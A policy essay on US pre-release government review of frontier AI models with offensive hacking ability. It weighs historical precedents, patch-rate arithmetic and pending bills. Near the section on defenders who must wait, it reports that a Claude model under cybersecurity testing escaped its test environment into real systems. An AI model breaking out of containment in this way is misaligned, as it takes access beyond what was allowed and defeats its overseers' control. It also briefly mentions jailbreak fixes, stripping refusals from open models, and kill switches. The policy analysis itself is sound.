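A study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel then designed a voluntary system. Authors would send a paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The NSA would return it promptly and explain any change or delay it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could go to a five-person panel. The NSA's director chose two of its members and the president's science adviser chose three. The author could still ignore the panel's advice and publish.

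By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers this way. It raised security concerns about only two, and Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. The agency still disliked the arrangement, because a journal might publish a breakthrough before the reviewers had finished. Davida, the only member of the study group to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. David Sacks had a similar fear when he objected to the draft executive order in May 2026.

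Davida's fear did not come true for research papers. The voluntary review was still running twelve years after Pierce called it a failure in 1984, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). The NSA had asked for only a few changes in that time, and the council saw no lasting harm to research.

### Encryption as a weapon

Companies that sold encryption had a much harder time than professors who wrote about it. Until 1996 the State Department treated most strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence to sell it abroad, and the NSA advised on which licences to grant. The rules depended largely on the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Software makers could generally export products with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles the possibilities, so the 128-bit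 keys that Americans could use at home were vastly harder to guess. In 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with a network of ordinary computers.

The government also tried to change what companies sold at home. In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that would encrypt calls. In April 1993 the White House proposed a standard built around the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls but let the police recover the key. Nearly every written comment the government received opposed the plan. Officials adopted it anyway in 1994 as a voluntary standard, and AT&T put the chip in its phone, according to the National Research Council, but few people bought it.

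Meanwhile, encryption spread abroad. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, a strong encryption program, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, because the export rules did not stop anyone from mailing a book overseas. Daniel Bernstein and other cryptographers challenged the rules in court as limits on speech. President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list at the end of 1996, and in January 2000 the department let companies export most retail products with keys of any length after a single review.

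The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, which helped the NSA read foreign messages for longer. They also left a weakness in many websites and browsers, which still supported the old export-grade codes fifteen years after the government dropped the policy. In 2015, researchers showed that an attacker could make these sites and browsers use those codes and then read the traffic, including Americans' traffic.

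### Two papers on bird flu

By late 2011, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

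The government referred the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. On 20 December 2011 the NIH announced the board's advice to publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Neither journal was legally obliged to follow the advice, but both held the papers while the government looked for a way to give the full text to scientists and health officials who needed it. The government never found a workable way to do this.

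In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, which ended up lasting a year. At a World Health Organization meeting in February, most of the experts favoured publishing both papers in full after a further delay. The American board reviewed revised versions in late March and changed its advice, backing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, partly because the new drafts made it clearer how the findings could help countries watch for dangerous mutations. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June, four and six months after the request.

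The Americans had relied on advice, but the Dutch government used a legal power. It told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his revised paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012.

### A deadline for software flaws

People who found flaws in software used to disagree bitterly about when to publish them. A company told privately might do nothing for months, but if the flaw was published immediately, attackers could use it before a repair existed. The compromise was to tell the company privately and publish after a fixed period. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which the US government helped to fund, adopted a limit of 45 days in 2000. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, chose 90 days when it started in 2014, and many researchers now use a similar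 period.

No official has to approve the publication. The deadline also holds when the company asks for more time. In January 2015, Microsoft asked Google to wait until a Tuesday, when it planned to repair a Windows flaw, but the 90 days ran out on the Sunday before and Google published. Microsoft complained that Google had put customers at risk by not waiting two more days. Google soon added a grace period of up to 14 days for companies that had already scheduled a repair. Project Zero credits deadlines with speeding up repairs. Companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days in 2018.

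In August 2008, Boston's transit authority won a court order that kept three MIT students from giving a conference talk on weaknesses in its fare cards. The conference had already handed out their slides. Ten days later, another judge refused to extend the order.

### Two precedents from AI

OpenAI staggered a model release seven years before anyone in government asked it to. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for the time, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

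OpenAI reported then that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its research partners had found that readers thought the model's articles credible and that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time, but OpenAI considered it too unreliable to use alone. The lack of visible misuse may mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, that the model was less dangerous than OpenAI feared, or that misuse went unnoticed.

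The delay did not stop others from building similar models. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. That month, two recent Brown University graduates published their own model of the same size, more than two months before OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2. Training their model took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was more than any model known at the time had used. Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model weights and what their safety tests had found, but the order gave the government no power to delay a release. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not completed the rule when Trump revoked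 the order on 20 January 2025.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Legal force | How long | Who reviewed it | Appeal | Did others soon reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent secrecy | Order, with prison for disclosure | A year, renewable without limit | The agency that wants secrecy | To the Commerce Secretary | Usually impossible to tell |
| *The Progressive* | Request, then a court order | About six months | A federal judge | To a higher court | Yes, a hobbyist did |
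| NSA review of papers | Voluntary | Short, alongside the journal's review | The NSA | To a panel of five | Not known |
| Encryption exports | Licence | Decades, until 2000 | State or Commerce, with NSA advice | Lawsuits, with mixed results | Yes, widely |
| Bird flu papers | Request | Four and six months | Outside experts | None, but the board reconsidered | Two teams had already got similar results |
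| Software flaws | Custom | Often 90 days | Nobody; the finder sets the date | The finder may allow more time | Sometimes |
| GPT-2 | The company's choice | Nearly nine months | OpenAI and its research partners | Not applicable | Yes, within about six months |
| 2023 reporting duty | Duty to report | No delay | Commerce | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-5.6 | Request | At most 13 days | US officials | None | A rival model already had similar skills |

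The column on reproduction probably makes secrecy look less effective than it is, because people are more likely to notice secrecy when it fails and somebody else publishes the same idea. Some of the 6,000 hidden patents may describe things that no other country has worked out, but the public has no way to know.

### Which cases resemble a frontier model?

The bird flu case is the closest to the GPT-5.6 request. In both cases, officials asked for a delay they had no clear power to order, the recipients agreed, and full release followed. The recipients also depended on the government, which funded the two flu laboratories and both buys from and regulates AI developers. But the flu researchers knew who was judging their work and why. A panel of outside experts gave its reasons in public and reported its votes. OpenAI's customers did not learn the criteria for the preview or what CAISI's tests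 had found.

Once *Nature* had printed a flu paper's method, nobody could recall it, so any caution had to come before publication. OpenAI can still restrict or withdraw GPT-5.6 because it serves the model through an API. It gave this kind of control as one of its reasons for selling GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, only through an API in 2020. This control makes a mistaken release easier to limit, which weakens the case for a long delay, although a developer cannot undo an attack that a customer has already carried out with the model's help. The comparison with a scientific paper fits open models much better.

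The review under Executive Order 14409 has more in common with the NSA's review of cryptography papers. In both, the NSA examines work that could affect its own spying, and participation is voluntary. Wallerstein warned in 1982 that the arrangement might not suit other fields, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, the NSA understood the subject thoroughly, and very few papers raised concerns. Frontier AI is similar in that only a handful of companies build the strongest models and the NSA knows a great deal about hacking. But concerns are unlikely to be rare. Each new flagship model tends to be better at hacking than the last, so officials may have concerns about most of them.

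The cryptographers also had a five-member panel to turn to, and the president's science adviser was to choose three of its members. The order gives developers no similar panel. Copying the old design would not guarantee independence, because the science adviser's office was one of the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June 2026.

Anthropic's experience in June was more like that of the encryption companies, because Commerce used export law against a product already on sale. In both cases the government struggled to show that foreigners could not get something comparable elsewhere. Foreign buyers of encryption software kept working copies, but Anthropic's foreign customers lost Fable 5 as soon as the company switched it off. An export control can therefore be far more effective against an AI service than it was against encryption, at least until a foreign developer offers an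 equally good model.

The software deadline is the best precedent for a preview meant to give defenders time. It has a known end date, which OpenAI's preview lacked. But it applies to one flaw at a time, and one company is usually responsible for the fix. A model like Mythos can find thousands of flaws in many companies' products, some of which, such as old hospital equipment, may never be fixed. It would be hard to set one deadline that suited all of them.

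## Does a delay of a few weeks make anyone safer?

A delay helps if defenders use it to find and repair flaws before attackers get a model that is equally good at hacking. The delay itself repairs nothing. If nobody does any work in the meantime, attackers find the same flaws a few weeks later. The security case therefore rests on four conditions:

- defenders have the model, or somebody who has it tells them what it found;
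- they write repairs and install them;
- attackers cannot get an equivalent model elsewhere;
- nobody steals the weights.

It is hard to tell how far the GPT-5.6 preview met even the first of these. OpenAI did not name its first customers, so outsiders don't know how many of them were looking for flaws.

### How much is a head start worth?

Suppose owners repair half of the still-vulnerable systems every h days. A delay of D days then protects a share of 1 − 2^(−D/h) of the systems that were vulnerable at the start. If h is 60, the 13-day wait for GPT-5.6 would protect about 14 per cent of them, the full 30 days in Executive Order 14409 about 29 per cent, and 90 days about 65 per cent.

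Measured repair times can replace the round number of sixty. The security company Qualys supplied more than a billion repair records for Verizon's annual report on data breaches. The records cover flaws on CISA's public list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35 per cent of cases in 2025 were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw. That implies an h of about 18.5 days.

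Verizon also found that the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, CyberScoop reported. The typical time may be longer, because the organisations Verizon studied had fully repaired only 26 per cent of the listed flaws, and the median presumably leaves out many that they never finished repairing. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* gives 159 days for flaws of every kind, based on an older study of more than 500 firms.

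| Basis for h | h in days | 13-day delay | 30-day delay | 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round number | 60 | 14% | 29% | 65% |
| Known-exploited flaws, all cases (Abbasi) | 18.5 | 39% | 68% | 97% |
| Median time to full repair (CyberScoop) | 43 | 19% | 38% | 77% |
| All flaws, older data (Empirical Security) | 159 | 6% | 12% | 32% |

A 13-day delay could protect between a sixteenth and two-fifths of systems. The slower rows may be the better guide to flaws that a new model finds. CISA lists only flaws that attackers are already using, so owners hurry to fix them. They have less reason to hurry over a flaw that nobody has used in an attack yet.

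The formula overstates the benefit of long delays. Abbasi found that 9 per cent of cases had no prospect of being repaired soon. Allowing for these cases lowers the 97 per cent in the table to about 89, but barely changes the results for 13 and 30 days.

A harder problem is that h depends partly on the model. Repairs slowed in 2025 because the number of cases grew by 78 per cent in a year, even though the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days. A model that finds thousands of new flaws adds them to the same queue, so h may rise during the delay.

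### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

The table mostly covers flaws that already have a patch. With a new model, somebody first has to find the flaw, confirm it and write the patch. In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. A 13-day delay would end the day before the average patch was ready. A 30-day delay would leave 16 days to install it, enough to protect about 45 per cent of systems at the fastest rate in the table, 23 per cent at the middle rate and 7 per cent at the slowest.

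Companies that own their code have done much better than that average might suggest. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them as high or critical severity. One release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

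Open-source projects have struggled to keep up with the flaws reported to them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down. By 2 November, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 projects, with 629 patched. About 12 per cent had therefore been patched after nearly seven months of restricted access, although Anthropic had reported many of the flaws only recently and had not checked all of them.

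"Patched" on the dashboard means that the maintainers released a fix, whether or not anybody installed it. One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices, and could have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library's maintainers fixed it, but device makers then have to include the new version in their own updates, and some never will.

Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck doubts that the findings mattered much. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two of them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated another six as low severity. His count is a useful check on Anthropic's totals, but it can't show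 that the restriction was unnecessary. Attackers did not have Mythos, Anthropic had kept most of its findings secret, and a successful head start would also have resulted in few attacks.

Anthropic intends to shorten its disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Its policy until now has followed the industry's usual 90 days. The shorter period would make sense if Anthropic expects others to find the same flaws soon, but volunteer maintainers who already can't keep up would have a third as long to fix them.

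### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, defenders nearly lost their head start in fixing PHP, the programming language behind some 70 per cent of websites. Researchers had found several bugs in it in 2024, but nobody could see how to exploit them, so the bugs stayed in the code. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that in 2026 a team at the security firm Calif used AI to build working exploits and privately told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language.

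The maintainers planned to patch PHP2Shell in an ordinary security release, but leaked details and a broken embargo turned it into an emergency (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop*, 2026). The first attacks came on 17 October, four days before the patches (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, 2026). Mass activity began soon after the patches came out.

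The attackers achieved very little. By 22 October, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. The German cybersecurity agency found the flaws more complicated to exploit than expected (Constantin 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Japanese banks had taken services offline as a precaution. Later in the month, attackers succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no widespread exploitation.

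In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asked in December whether it had all been an overreaction. The lack of damage could mean that defenders patched in time or that the flaws were too hard to exploit, and both explanations are probably partly right.

*Reclaiming the PHP2Shell* (Jadin, 2026) reports that Reclaim Hosting, a company that runs websites for its customers, patched all its shared and managed servers within a day of the release. If all defenders patched that fast, even a delay of a few days would protect nearly everyone. But the patches covered only PHP 8.2 and later. Reclaim upgraded its managed customers from older versions, while site owners elsewhere who did not upgrade stayed exposed, and no delay would have helped them.

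The PHP maintainers got their head start from a private warning, which didn't require keeping any model off the market. Delaying a newer model would have made no difference, because the researchers built the exploits with tools they already had. The case also suggests that defenders could make good use of a preview by having the new model recheck old bug reports that people once dismissed as harmless.

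A repair can help attackers, who compare the new code with the old to see what changed. WordPress, the most popular software for building websites, fixed a critical flaw on 17 July 2026. Attacks began about ninety minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*. Wordfence, which sells a firewall for WordPress sites, protected its paying customers that day. Users of its free version had to wait another 30 days (Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026)). When preview partners publish repairs, they therefore protect people who update promptly but may expose those who don't.

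Some attackers don't wait for a repair. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* found that attackers had used 23 per cent of known-exploited flaws on or before the day the flaws were published, down from 29 per cent in 2025. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* looked at 52 prominent cases and found that half were attacked before disclosure. Delaying a model does nothing about flaws that attackers already know, but giving it to defenders sooner might help.

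### When does a rival model catch up?

Delay stops protecting anyone once attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere, so D in the formula can be no longer than the nearest rival's lag.

American rivals can be close behind. Eighty days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI published results that put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with it on ExploitBench. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that "many other AI companies" would have models of that class within 6 to 12 months (2 December 2026 at the earliest) and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

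Estimates for open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, are less certain. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that they lagged behind the best models by about three months on average. Epoch measured general ability, but a model can be further behind in hacking than in other skills.

None of these lags would shorten a 13-day or 30-day delay to a model that was ahead of the rest. An 80-day lag would shorten a 90-day delay slightly, lowering the protected share from 77 to 72 per cent if h is 43. But if a rival released an equivalent model on day 10 of a 30-day review, the share would drop from 38 to 15 per cent.

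GPT-5.6 was not clearly ahead of GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale and had done nearly as well as Mythos in the British simulation of an attack on a company network. If GPT-5.5 counts as equivalent, the lag was zero and the delay protected nobody. But GPT-5.6 Sol did better than both in that simulation, so the delay may have gained some time.

Alex Stamos objected to the June order against Anthropic, arguing that other public models already posed the same risks. That seems right for the minor flaws described in Amazon's report, but it doesn't follow that those models could match Fable or Mythos at harder work, such as writing the Firefox exploits.

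A rival's open model would do more to end defenders' head start than an equally capable American model released behind filters, because attackers can strip out the open model's refusals.

Even without an equally capable model, other people may find the same flaws one at a time. By November, Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 of its findings as duplicates, up from two in September, according to VulnCheck. Garrity says the flaws sat unrepaired for so long that somebody else got to them first. Some of the duplicates could also be repeats within Anthropic's own scans.

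### What can testers learn in 30 days?

According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the US government's tests are meant to gauge a model's offensive abilities before wider release. A month is long enough to find out that a model is dangerous. Within weeks of the announcement of Mythos Preview, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks.

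Testing before launch also gives the developer time to fix jailbreaks, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. This benefit doesn't depend on software repair rates, because a developer can change a filter for every user at once, whereas a software flaw may need repairing on millions of machines. But fixing jailbreaks justifies holding a model back only while testers are still finding serious weaknesses, and they may never stop finding them.

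Showing that a model is safe takes much longer, if it is possible at all. Sol's seven successes in ten runs of the British simulation are consistent with a true success rate from about 35 to 93 per cent. If Sol and Mythos Preview were equally capable at this task, a gap as wide as seven successes to three would occur by chance in nearly one comparison in five. Testers could narrow that range with more runs, but they would still be measuring performance on a simulated network, without the people who defend a real one.

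Testers also cannot try everything that users will. When OpenAI opened the preview, it wrote that benchmarks "cannot capture every way a model may be used". Customers build new tools around a model for months after launch, and a tool that lets it work longer or check its own results can make it better at hacking. People who looked at the PHP bugs in 2024 saw no way to exploit them, but somebody found one two years later. Similarly, if a tester fails to get a working exploit out of a model in 30 days, someone else may still get one later.

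Without CAISI's results, outsiders can't know what the US government learned about GPT-5.6 during the preview. Even a perfect test of the model's hacking ability would leave out much of what officials need to know, because the value of a delay depends heavily on how fast defenders repair their systems and how soon a rival catches up.

### The defenders who have to wait

OpenAI's main objection was that a limited preview keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others. This objection has some force, because Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, while the GPT-5.6 preview began with about 20 customers. If the work of preview partners reaches only half of the affected systems, a delay protects half as large a share of them. With h at 43 days, a 13-day delay would then protect less than 10 per cent.

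A short list of organisations can still cover a lot of software if it includes the right ones. Most of the 150 organisations that joined Project Glasswing in June maintain code or run services that many others depend on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A hospital benefits when its supplier uses the model to repair the hospital's software, even if the hospital never gets access. This argument holds only if partners are chosen for the software they maintain, and outsiders cannot check whether that was the case for the GPT-5.6 list.

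Defenders outside a preview also have other tools. In three weeks that spring, companies used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own code. A developer can also give more defenders access to a model without opening it to everyone. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that Anthropic merged its defensive programmes into three levels of access in October, though experts still saw fixing vulnerabilities as the bottleneck. OpenAI's objection is therefore stronger against a list of 20 than against staged release in general.

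Restrictions might also push customers towards Chinese models. O'Brien reported that Stamos had this competition in mind when he called the order against Anthropic "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do". Few businesses would rebuild their products over a 13-day wait. Anthropic's foreign customers had a better reason to consider it, because they lost a working product overnight and did not know when it would return. A company that runs an open model on its own machines can't lose access that way. But no developer is watching for misuse of that model, so a policy that pushed many users towards open models would make attacks harder to detect.

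A delay also leaves the model running inside the company that built it. If someone stole the weights during those weeks, attackers would have the model without its filters while most defenders were still waiting for access. A longer delay gives thieves more time, so the developer's security matters at least as much as the length of the review.

Some accidents can happen before any customer uses a model. On 30 July, according to the list of publications on its *Security* page, Anthropic reported three cases in which a Claude model undergoing cybersecurity evaluations had got out of a test environment onto the internet and into real systems. The unpublished federal framework limits how many employees may use a model during the 30-day review, which should reduce some of this risk. But the review consists largely of having a powerful new model attempt hacking tasks, and a government laboratory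 would have to isolate it at least as well as its developer does.

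## Should officials decide case by case, or should Congress set rules?

In June 2026, US officials decided model by model whether a release could go ahead. Their critics mostly accept that the government should sometimes hold a model back. Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, says the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, calls security review before release "reasonable in principle". Both object to officials deciding in private, without rules from Congress.

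### The case for discretion

Officials can act much faster than Congress. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published a draft of a broad AI law, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced the core of it as a bill on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called those seven weeks fast for Congress. In that time, the Commerce Department imposed and lifted its order against Anthropic, and OpenAI took GPT-5.6 from a limited preview to general sale.

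A law can also regulate the wrong thing, because developers often don't know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Mythos Preview can hack, for example, though nobody trained it to. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that favours independent checks on AI, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the technology "moves faster than any law can keep up with".

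Officials may have good reason to keep their thresholds secret. Publishing an exact threshold would show other governments which hacking abilities worry the United States, and a developer could tune a model to score just below it. De Mooy agrees that some technical details should stay classified.

Case-by-case talks can address details that a general rule would miss. Anthropic built a filter against the one technique in Amazon's report, made some promises about later models, and had both of its models available again within three weeks. The administration prefers to work this way. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the signing of the accord on 29 September, Vice President JD Vance praised cooperation with AI companies as an alternative to regulating them.

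### Objections and replies

There is no published standard for which models officials will want to review. De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict this before it finishes training a model. She points out that export rules have for decades set public thresholds, such as those for encryption key lengths and computer hardware performance, while officials have kept their assessment methods classified.

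Hacking ability is much harder to measure than key length, which anyone can read off a product. Legislators have often used computing power as a substitute because developers know that figure before training starts. De Mooy concedes that it is a poor measure of danger. A company can stay just under the threshold, better algorithms need less computing power, and cheap additional training can give a finished model new abilities. She would use a public threshold only to decide which models officials review, and rely on tests that could stay secret to judge them. That seems workable. Developers would know to expect a review, though not whether their models would pass.

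Senators have had trouble finding out who decides. In August, several senators asked the administration which laws it would use to restrict models and which officials made those decisions. The Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) names seven bodies that might have a role, including the Commerce Department and the National Security Council.

Developers have no appeal under the current system. De Mooy wants officials to give a developer a written explanation, a way to get a restriction lifted, and an appeal to a different part of the government. Defenders of the current system could answer that GPT-5.6 reached the public after 13 days, before most appeals would have begun, and that a developer who can lawfully refuse a request doesn't need an appeal. But Anthropic could not lawfully refuse the June order, which had no end date.

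De Mooy also proposes a remedy that doesn't require a hearing. Officials would have a maximum period for review, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. But officials have no clear power to stop a release to Americans. If time ran out on a dangerous model, they could again only ask the developer to delay it. A deadline therefore works best alongside a new statute.

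**Favouritism and retaliation.** Conner imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee, but not the Democrats, early access to a model before an election, or delaying one company's model while letting a rival in which the president's family has invested release its own. He also thinks officials might secretly demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release.

Nobody has shown that any of this has happened, and officials restricted OpenAI as well as Anthropic. But the worry has some basis, because Judge Lin found in August that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, although an appeals court rejected a similar claim a month later. A statute would not remove the risk, because most of the bills before Congress would give power to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order.

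A statute could, however, require officials to keep records that judges could review. Judge Lin had a four-page Pentagon memo to examine, but a judge would have much less evidence if officials made a request by phone.

In early September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent the White House a letter asking it to publish its review framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had shown the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

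Today, few small firms build models strong enough for the review, and it exempts open models once they are released, but a small developer that is catching up needs to know what it will face. Small security firms and university researchers may also want to become trusted partners, who get models early. De Mooy notes that roughly 100 organisations had such access in the summer and that nobody had published the criteria for joining them. The White House could meet most of this objection by publishing the unclassified text.

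**Uncertainty for investors and customers.** Investors do not seem to have been very worried. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Its valuation in the summer was $965 billion. Anthropic's growth may have outweighed the risk of another shutdown.

Customers are more exposed than investors, who can spread their money across several AI companies. A hospital that has built its records system around one model can't replace it overnight. De Mooy says universities, health systems and banks learned in June that the government could switch off an important supplier without published criteria. A law would not end that risk, since the bills would also allow the government to stop a model, but it could let customers know the grounds for doing so.

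**Companies may be afraid to decline a voluntary review.** On the day OpenAI opened the GPT-5.6 preview, Sam Altman called it "bad news" and wrote that the company was launching this way "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". The request therefore probably caused most of the public's 13-day wait. Conner, who quotes the post, says a programme isn't really voluntary if the government punishes companies that don't comply.

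The White House responds that companies alone decide when to release a model. The best evidence for this would be a developer that openly declined a review and faced no consequences, but no such case is known. De Mooy suggests that officials could let developers advertise that a model had completed the review, a gentler incentive that would leave developers freer to decline.

### What the bills would do

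Congress could answer many of these objections without writing every technical detail into a statute. It could decide who reviews models, how long reviews can last and what right of appeal applies, and let a regulator update the thresholds.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that members of Congress had proposed by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

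The MONITOR Act has the strictest rules on release. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would test the models. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The Act would also go further by making approval a legal requirement, whereas OpenAI could lawfully have ignored the request in June.

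**The SAFE AI Act** would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed other people. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require humans to oversee that work, which might amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

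Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the emergency power as applying to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The Commerce Department would get that power almost at once, but most other provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

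Obernolte and Trahan introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July. It proposed an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). One set would define when a developer has changed a model so much that it counts as new, which would help with De Mooy's point about cheap additional training. The Under Secretary could also revise the thresholds for coverage, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend training or deployment in an emergency.

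Trahan released a revised version on 19 November. It covers a new kind of catastrophic risk, from AI systems that build better AI systems, but sets no binding federal safety standards. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups had told Senate leaders that any AI law must, at a minimum, include such standards. By that measure, SAFE is better than FRONTIER.

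Both versions of FRONTIER grew out of **the Great American AI Act**, a 269-page draft from June. It would have required companies with revenue above $500 million to produce a safety report before each new frontier model. Verifiers licensed by CAISI would have monitored the risks continuously and reported to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have gone to court, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. A judge would therefore have heard the developer's side before stopping the model, a protection Anthropic lacked in June.

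The Center for American Progress describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which dates from the summer, and FRONTIER as early attempts to give the government a lawful way to restrict a model. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". A kill switch matters most once a model is running, so it would do little to settle who may approve a launch.

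| Design | Who tests | What triggers review | Who can block a release | Appeal | Stage and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA and other agencies | The developer agrees to take part | Nobody; the review lasts up to 30 days | None | Framework complete since August 2026 |
| MONITOR | Independent verifiers | Plans to release an advanced model | The regulator, until it approves the model | Federal court, by default | Introduced 3 December 2026 |
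| SAFE | Government evaluators | Internal or outside use of a frontier model | The Commerce Secretary | Federal court, by default | Draft; emergency power almost at once, most of the rest after 18 months |
| FRONTIER | Independent verifiers | Size of the developer and its models | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order in the July version | Federal court, by default | Revised in November; July version allowed 180 days for rules |
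| Great American AI Act | Verifiers licensed by CAISI | A new frontier model from a large developer | A court, if an attorney general asks | A higher court | Draft of June 2026; its core became FRONTIER |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | A new frontier model | Nobody | Not needed | In force since January 2026 |

"By default" in the table means ordinary court review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress exempted export controls from that law and could do the same here, so whether this review applies will depend on the wording of the final bills. Jacobs and her co-sponsors have promised "due process".

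### Who should do the testing?

MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent verifiers, while SAFE relies on the government. Freedman favours a competitive market of verifiers because they could adapt faster than a written rule. Third Way, a centrist think tank, argues for mandatory vetting in *Check Before Launch* and considers both approaches strong.

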